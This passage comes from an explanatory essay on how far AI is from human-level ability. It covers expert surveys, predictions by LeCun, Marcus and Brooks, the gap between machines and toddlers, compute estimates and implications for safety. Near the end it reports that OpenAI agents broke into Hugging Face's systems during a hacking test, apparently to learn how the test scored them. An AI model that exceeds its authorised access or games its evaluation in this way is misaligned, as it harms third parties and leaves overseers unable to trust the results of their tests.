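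The framework has produced no results so far. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three imaginary systems, and say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also recommend testing a system with its built-in tools, and acknowledge that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent because they have a calculator. If tools are allowed, a high score for perception could come from writing code, as some high scores on picture puzzles did.

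### What researchers expect

Surveys ask researchers to make the overall judgement themselves. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran one for a report on the future of the field. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which came out in September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll by the news site Cybernews.

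| Survey | When people answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 475 people | By March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches lead to AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | When is there a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | When is there a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated? | 2098 |
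| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April and May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; if so, 2050 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | Does AGI already exist? | 22% said yes |
| Cybernews, same poll | October 2026 | Does AGI require a fundamental breakthrough? | 52% said yes |

None of these samples represents everyone who works on AI. Of the people who answered AAAI's survey, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and 10% replied. The organisers think their sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a possible bias in the other direction, since people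 who choose to study AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

The question behind AAAI's 76% was about current approaches in general, but people often quote the figure as a verdict on language models, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question also had no date. Someone could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected a new method to produce AGI within two years or expected AGI in 2090.

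People who doubt current methods don't always expect AGI to be far off, as the Cybernews poll shows. Of its 103 respondents, 66% said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 52% said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have said both, though that is only about 19 people.

### How the wording changes the date

In a single survey, AI Impacts got 2042 as the date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the date by which they could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date presumably shouldn't be later than the first. The survey's organisers say they don't know why the difference is so large. Perhaps people imagine a list of separate skills when they read "task", and a nurse on a ward when they read "occupation". Quoting 2042 without 2098 makes these opinions seem more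 settled than they are.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard for AGI, which requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person. A system could meet this standard without being able to button a coat. The Cybernews poll used a much looser standard, which required only that a system do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Some respondents thought current systems already met it.

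Stricter definitions don't always produce later dates, though. AI Impacts asked about every task, which seems to include physical ones, and still got an earlier date than the Forecasting Research Institute did. The two groups asked different people in different ways.

The panel's date of 2050 is also conditional. It is the median year that experts gave on the assumption that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which they considered 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall probability for each date:

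| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this calculation, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. It is only approximate, because it combines medians from two separate questions.

The panelists were forecasting their own panel's opinion, not whether AGI will exist. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, had earlier pointed out that the institute presented forecasts of what panelists would say as if they were ordinary probabilities. The institute then corrected its report.

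### How the date of a survey matters

When researchers answered AI Impacts in December 2024, GPT-5 did not yet exist. The results were about 21 months old when they came out. The date for every task had also been moving closer with each survey:

| People answered in | 50% chance that machines can do every task by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says the questions stayed almost the same over the first three surveys, so changes in wording can't explain why the forecasts moved. Some of the movement might come from changes in who answered, since AI Impacts surveyed about 700 people from two venues in 2022 and 2,778 from six in 2023, when the forecast date moved by 12 years.

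Forecasters can also move their predicted dates in both directions. FutureSearch reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two prominent AI forecasters, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

### Predictions that have reached their date

Researchers have also made predictions specific enough to check. The table lists well-known predictions by sceptics, several about abilities that children have, followed by well-known optimistic ones.

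| Who and when | Prediction | Verdict, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Text will never teach a language model that an object moves with the table it is on | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | In 2029, AI will manage no more than two of five tasks, such as cooking in any kitchen | Open |
| Gary Marcus, 2024 | By the end of 2027, AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks | Open |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory will demonstrate a robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | Right |
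| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Robot hands with real dexterity won't be generally available before 2030 | Open |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No robot will understand people as a six-year-old does within his lifetime | Open |
| Alan Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a computer will pass for a person at least 30% of the time in five-minute typed conversations | Wrong, about 25 years early |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Wrong, about 30 years early |
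| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| South Korea's information ministry, 2006 | Every home in the country will have a robot by 2020 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Wrong |
| Leaders of AI companies, 2025 | Human-level AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029 | Open |

This list shows which kinds of prediction went wrong, and how much that judgment depends on their exact wording. It can't show how often either side is right, because people remember striking failures better than sensible forecasts.

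LeCun gave his example in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said that no text explains this because it is too obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. He was wrong about this example. Within about a year, GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, could correctly say what happens to the object. Either someone had written the fact down, or the model had inferred it from related facts. LeCun's broader view that text is a poor way to learn physics could still be right, and a single question that became famous online is a weak test of it.

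Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote about common sense with Ernest Davis, offered Musk a bet of $100,000 in 2022. Musk didn't accept it. Marcus listed five things that AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
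- Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus would lose his bet if AI could do at least three of his five tasks. AI has made a lot of progress on code and proofs, though "reliably" and "arbitrary" are high standards. The kitchen task is the safest for him for now, since π0.7 rarely managed to use even the air fryer without step-by-step guidance.

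Marcus's second bet is with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who gave him ten-to-one odds. This bet has less to do with childhood skills. One of its ten tasks is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and GPT-6 Astra has shown that it can do this at least with simple games. But three others require Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. Marcus would win if AI managed the other seven tasks but failed these three, which almost no adult could do either.

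Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. Most give a date before which something won't happen. For a robot that can cope with a home's stairs, clutter and narrow gaps, he gave 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. Physical Intelligence's robot cleaned unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms in 2025, but it moved on wheels and couldn't climb stairs, so the prediction held.

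Another of Brooks's predictions held more narrowly. He expected that before 2023 nobody would demonstrate a conversational program that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repetitive patterns. The prediction arguably held only because he specified "long-term" context. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could follow a conversation far better than earlier programs, but it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

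Turing, Simon and Newell were better at predicting what machines would do than when. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute typed conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a persona. Simon's broader prediction of 1965 has not come true, more than 40 years after its deadline. Household robots are late too. South Korea's ministry expected one in every home by 2020, but Figure's was still failing often in 2026.

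The most important optimistic forecasts have not yet been resolved. Leaders at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted human-level AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence.

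However, experts have recently been too cautious about some shorter-term progress. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task an AI model could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

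The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems publishable in top journals. AI systems were already proving research-level theorems by 2026. Software tasks and theorem proving don't require a body, so these errors don't show that experts are equally wrong about robots.

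## Does the gap show that human-level AI is distant?

Experts have been wrong about AI in both directions, so it would help to have an argument about its future that relies less on their intuition. The gap between machines and young children seems to supply one:

1. Today's AI systems lack an ability that young children have.
2. Human-level AI needs that ability.
3. Current methods won't supply it, and nobody will find another method soon.
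4. So human-level AI is a long way off, and superhuman AI is at least as far away.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. But the third premise contains two claims, and some of the best-known sceptics commit to only one of them, that current methods will fail.

### What the sceptics claim

LeCun is the clearest example. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in May 2025 that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. In an April 2026 lecture, he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he told a conference machines can't yet do what a 10-year-old can.

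But LeCun expects a better method. He co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a financial interest in language models being a dead end. At Brown he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) blames overconfident forecasts on four mistakes. People treat success at a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. They describe programs with flattering words such as "learn" and "understand". They also think of intelligence as separate from the body. Mitchell considers common sense the main barrier, and thinks machines will need the core knowledge that infants have. She writes that "no one yet knows how" to give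 it to them, but she doesn't say how long finding out will take.

Mitchell also cites Gary Marcus's example of charades. Go is hard for people, but charades may be harder for machines because it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds. Marcus hasn't changed his overall view. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

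Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, is more willing to give a number. In October 2025, he told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that he thought fixing AI models' weaknesses, which include forgetting what users tell them, would take about ten years. He compared the models to "savant kids", who have perfect memories and can pass PhD quizzes but otherwise think like children in kindergarten or elementary school. He said his estimate came from intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

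A month later, Ilya Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He meant that they need far more examples to learn something, and that what they learn is less useful in new situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. Sutskever is hopeful because human learning proves that such learning is possible, and he concludes that some principle of machine learning would probably reproduce it.

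### How long named gaps have lasted

Researchers have been naming things that machines can't do for decades, so we can check how long those gaps stayed open.

| What machines couldn't do | Who said so, and when | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and move as well as a one-year-old | Moravec, 1988 | Machines became good at recognising objects in pictures from about 2012, but robots still often fail at chores | Partly open after 38 years |
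| Combine new words as people do | Critics of neural networks, 1980s | A small network matched people on one test in 2023 | More than 30 years |
| Work out what "it" refers to | Hector Levesque, 2011 | A language model scored 90.1% in 2019 | 8 years |
| Find the rule behind colored grids | François Chollet, 2019 | Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026 | Under 7 years |
| Carry on a conversation | Mitchell, 2021 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Under 2 years |
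| Know that an object moves with the table it is on | LeCun, 2022 | GPT-3.5 answered correctly | About a year |
| Learn unfamiliar games by playing them | ARC Prize, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness in September 2026 | 6 months |

These gaps aren't a fair sample, because people remember the ones that closed dramatically. Even so, the gaps that closed within two years all involved text or simple grids, and the one that has lasted longest involves a body. A machine's failure on a written test is therefore weak evidence that machines will still fail in five years, while a failure at household chores is better evidence.

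A sceptic could reply that models passed these tests while the gaps remained. Sutskever suggests this might happen because companies choose the tasks they use to train a model with reinforcement learning, and may take ideas from the tests they want it to do well on. He imagines a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks models are more like the first student, so we can learn less about a model from a high score than we could about most people.

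This is a good reason to distrust individual scores. But if sceptics can dismiss every success as mere practice, no result could show that a gap had closed. Their reply is much stronger when they say in advance what would count as closing the gap, as Marcus did in his bets.

Karpathy's experience shows how quickly a weakness can shrink. In October 2025, he told Patel that coding agents had been little help with nanochat, his program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot. They kept trying to add a standard component for coordinating graphics processors, even though he had written his own. He said agents were bad at writing code that nobody had written before, and agreed that this was one reason for his longer timelines. Fortune (2025) reported that he also accused many companies of exaggerating what agents could do.

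Two months later, Karpathy was calling agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). He thought agents had become much more coherent in December, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. His example was an agent that took 30 minutes to build a dashboard for analysing video, which he said would have been a weekend's work three months earlier.

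A dashboard is fairly ordinary software, so the example doesn't show that agents had become good at unfamiliar code. Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents weakens one of the reasons he gave for his ten-year forecast, but it doesn't mean he withdrew the forecast.

### Whether human-level AI needs what a toddler has

If human-level AI has to match people at every cognitive task, then by definition it needs a child's cognitive abilities. But a system could take over most office work, or help someone attack a power grid, without meeting that definition. For most practical purposes, whether AI meets it matters less than whether AI can transform society or do great harm while lacking abilities a toddler has.

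One reason to doubt it, according to Mitchell, is that common sense, emotions, desires and a sense of self are closely connected in people, and it isn't clear that they can be separated. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, gives a related warning against assuming that such traits are quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

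Sutskever described a case to Patel that partly supports this. He had read about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, and he seemed fine on tests. But he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. He seems to have needed emotion to make sensible decisions, but not to do well on tests. A model could likewise have excellent test results and poor judgement.

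However, evidence about human brains can't show which abilities must go together in a machine. A model's abilities depend largely on what its developers train it to do, and models already have combinations of abilities that no person has. For example, no child who couldn't do a simple maze could solve the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

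LeCun accepts part of this. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models work well for coding and mathematics because reasoning in those subjects is largely symbol manipulation. He considers them narrow exceptions, and thinks language models will never manage everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. But much of AI research is coding and mathematics, so the models' skill at them could affect how long the other gaps last.

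### AI that does AI research

Even if human-level AI needs a toddler's grasp of the physical world, a system without that grasp might still help researchers find out sooner how to build it. The argument from the gap would then fail despite its second premise being true.

Leading companies say this has begun. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May. In September, it said Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26%. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step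 in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Independent evidence is less impressive. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. In a study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The share of code that AI writes can therefore greatly overstate how much AI speeds up finished work.

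These findings suggest that research is hard to automate, but they don't suggest that AI struggles with it for lack of an ability toddlers have. No four-year-old can judge whether an experiment answers a research question. Sutskever might answer that good judgement comes from the way people generalise, which children already do well. If he is right, agents will keep producing competent code and poor research until someone improves how they learn. But if more training on research tasks improves their judgement, agents could still lack a toddler's abilities without this limiting their research much.

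Robotics would benefit less than software in either case. An agent can run thousands of coding experiments overnight, but a robot practicing on real towels is limited by how fast it can physically fold them.

### Why not knowing how doesn't mean it will take long

Mitchell was right that in 2021 nobody knew how to give machines an infant's common sense, and nobody has a complete method now. That makes it uncertain when human-level AI will arrive, but it doesn't show that it is distant. Patel expressed this uncertainty when he told Karpathy that he couldn't say whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years.

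Technologies have arrived both sooner and later than early signs suggested. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Self-driving cars have taken longer. Karpathy mentioned a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle that drove itself in 1986, and a nearly perfect ride he took in an early Waymo car in about 2014. In 2025, he still considered self-driving unfinished.

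The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a crude rule for estimating how long something will last. If we observe it at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance that it will last at least as long as it already has. Moravec described the skills of a one-year-old that machines lacked in 1988, so the rule gives a 50% chance that machines will still lack them in 2064.

But we could apply the same rule to research effort instead of calendar time. Suppose, for illustration, that the total research effort on the problem doubles every year. Researchers would then do as much work in the coming year as in all previous years combined, and the rule would give an even chance of success by 2027. The gap doesn't show which version to use, so it can't show whether to expect the ability in one year or in 38.

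Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars provides a better reason to expect delays. He describes progress towards reliability as a "march of nines". Getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, because each step must remove nine in ten remaining failures. He thinks his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

We can apply this to Figure's robot, which finished 56% of its chores. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate:

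- At 56% success, the failure rate is 0.44, which is 0.36 nines.
- At 99.9% success, the failure rate is 0.001, which is 3 nines.
- The difference is 2.64 nines, which would take 4.4 to 6.6 years at Tesla's rate.

Even then, a robot that did ten chores a day would fail about once every 100 days. The estimate covers only the three chores in Figure's trial, and progress on household work might be faster or slower than progress on driving. Still, it shows that a method can work in a demonstration and be years from a dependable product. That supports a delay of several years, but not the much stronger claim that human-level AI is many decades away.

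Patel thinks other kinds of work might avoid some of this delay. Self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which existing models can now partly provide. Patel compared using AI in a new field to launching a self-driving service in a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thinks current models still have too many gaps, but he agreed that digital work is far easier to change than anything involving the physical world.

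Investors could also stop funding AI research. Mitchell describes a cycle in which exciting results attract investment, progress disappoints, and funding collapses in an "AI winter". Drew McDermott warned of one in 1984, and it began about five years later. LeCun says investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that relies on language models reaching human-level intelligence. If he is right that language models won't reach it, investors might also stop funding other approaches. That would be a reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI, but the wait would depend on how investors react as well as on what machines lack.

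### From toddler to adult

Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the comparison with children. They think a machine with a toddler's mind would soon overtake adults, because most of the difficult work would already be done.

Turing similarly assumed, in his plan for a child machine, that once an experimenter had a machine that could learn like a child, ordinary teaching would bring it to an adult level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument using a scale of minds that runs from mice through chimpanzees to people. The least and most intelligent adults are close together on this scale, so an AI that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might soon pass the top. Rich Sutton puts the difficult part even earlier. Patel quotes him as saying that someone who built a machine as intelligent as a squirrel would be most of the way to AGI.

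Machines would also have advantages that children lack. Sutskever imagines a superhuman learner as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can train for any job. Patel, who was interviewing him, pointed out that copies of such a system could each learn a different job and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The system could therefore come to know more than any person, even if each copy learned no faster than a person does.

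Today's models also have much of an adult's knowledge already. A language model that gained the toddler's abilities it lacks would already know chemistry and law, which a toddler still needs many years of school to learn. This strengthens the toddler-to-adult argument, because the missing abilities might be among the last that machines acquire.

The argument is weak because it needs a machine that *learns* like a toddler, and one that only *performs* like a toddler may be no closer to adult abilities. A robot trained on millions of hours of video could have a toddler's skills, such as stacking blocks, drinking from a cup and putting away toys, but it might need millions more hours to learn to tie a shoelace. Karpathy's comparison with kindergarten pupils can mislead people into thinking that models will grow up as children do. It is an example of the flattering language that Mitchell warns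 about.

A fast learner also needs something to learn from. Patel mentioned Quintin Pope's argument that people seem to have had modern minds about 60,000 years ago but took some 50,000 years to develop agriculture, because they first had to build a culture that passed on knowledge. Pope expects machines to be different, since they can train on existing human culture from the start. Karpathy replied that models don't yet build a culture of their own, for example by writing books for each other.

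If the toddler-to-adult argument is right, we can't assume that AI will take a long time to match an adult once it matches a child. AI could look clearly worse than a four-year-old in some ways until shortly before it overtook adults in nearly every way, so the gap would give us very little warning.

### Comparing computation

Another argument for expecting human-level AI soon compares the computation that a child's brain performs with the computation used to train a model. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that Mitchell quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance. Five years contain about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, so the total by a child's fifth birthday is:

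10¹⁵ × 1.6 × 10⁸ = 1.6 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 130 times as many. The table adds two later models, using estimates that Epoch AI labels speculative. Its last column assumes that the brain performs a thousand times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated.

| Model | Operations in training | Compared with five years of a brain at 10¹⁵ a second | Compared with five years of a brain at 10¹⁸ a second |
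|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 130 times as many | 0.13 times as many |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 420 times as many | 0.42 times as many |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,200 times as many | 3.2 times as many |

If a child's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, developers already have far more computation than it uses in five years, so they would lack only the right method. Someone could find that method at any time, and might not need a bigger computer to use it.

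The comparison proves little, though. Its result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, as the table shows, and Sutskever thinks neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough *given the right software*, which he says may be very hard to create. A child's brain gets much of its equivalent of software from evolution, which the calculation leaves out.

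Even if we accept the estimate, it fits two opposite conclusions. An optimist can say that computation is no longer the obstacle. A sceptic can say that GPT-4's learning method is much worse than a child's, because it used 130 times as much computation as a five-year-old and still lacked some of the child's abilities. Mitchell also objects to treating the brain as the only thing a machine has to match, because she thinks people's bodies play a large part in how they think.

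### What follows for safety

In 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed there yet, he argued, so there was no point working on the problem now. His argument has some force if human-level AI is very far away. Safety researchers could be studying machines quite unlike the ones people eventually build, and they might help more people by working on the harms of existing systems.

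The AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that the comparison leaves out what people are trying to do. He thought a more accurate comparison would be a project to move the whole human race to Mars with no plan for what to breathe on arrival. Companies are spending huge sums to build human-level AI, so they should work out how to control it before they succeed. When to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as how far away the danger is. If making advanced AI safe takes 20 years and human-level AI arrives in 25, researchers can wait only five years before starting.

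Mitchell doubts some of the dangers that Russell and Bostrom describe. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate system that decides to restore the atmosphere by getting rid of people. Mitchell objects that Russell seems to assume a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense. But the machine in his example might understand that people want to live and still be dangerous, if its designers had given it a goal that left this out. Mitchell's best answer is that understanding and goals develop together in people, but we don't know whether they must do so in machines.

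AI systems with uneven abilities can cause harm long before anyone settles whether human-level AI is distant. LeCun warned at Brown that it might be dangerous to let AI agents act when they can't predict the consequences. On this view, the gap between AI and a child is a safety problem. An agent that can write expert code but doesn't realise that deleting a folder will destroy the only copy of someone's photographs is more dangerous than one that can't write code.

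A model can do serious damage without having a toddler's abilities. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. Scores on children's picture puzzles would have been a very poor guide to the agents' hacking ability, so developers have to test dangerous abilities directly.

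Better world models would help only with some of these dangers. If an agent causes harm because it doesn't foresee what its actions will do, teaching it to predict consequences should make it safer. If it foresees the harm and goes ahead because it has the wrong goal, the same improvement could make it better at causing harm. LeCun's research addresses the first problem, while Russell is more worried about the second.
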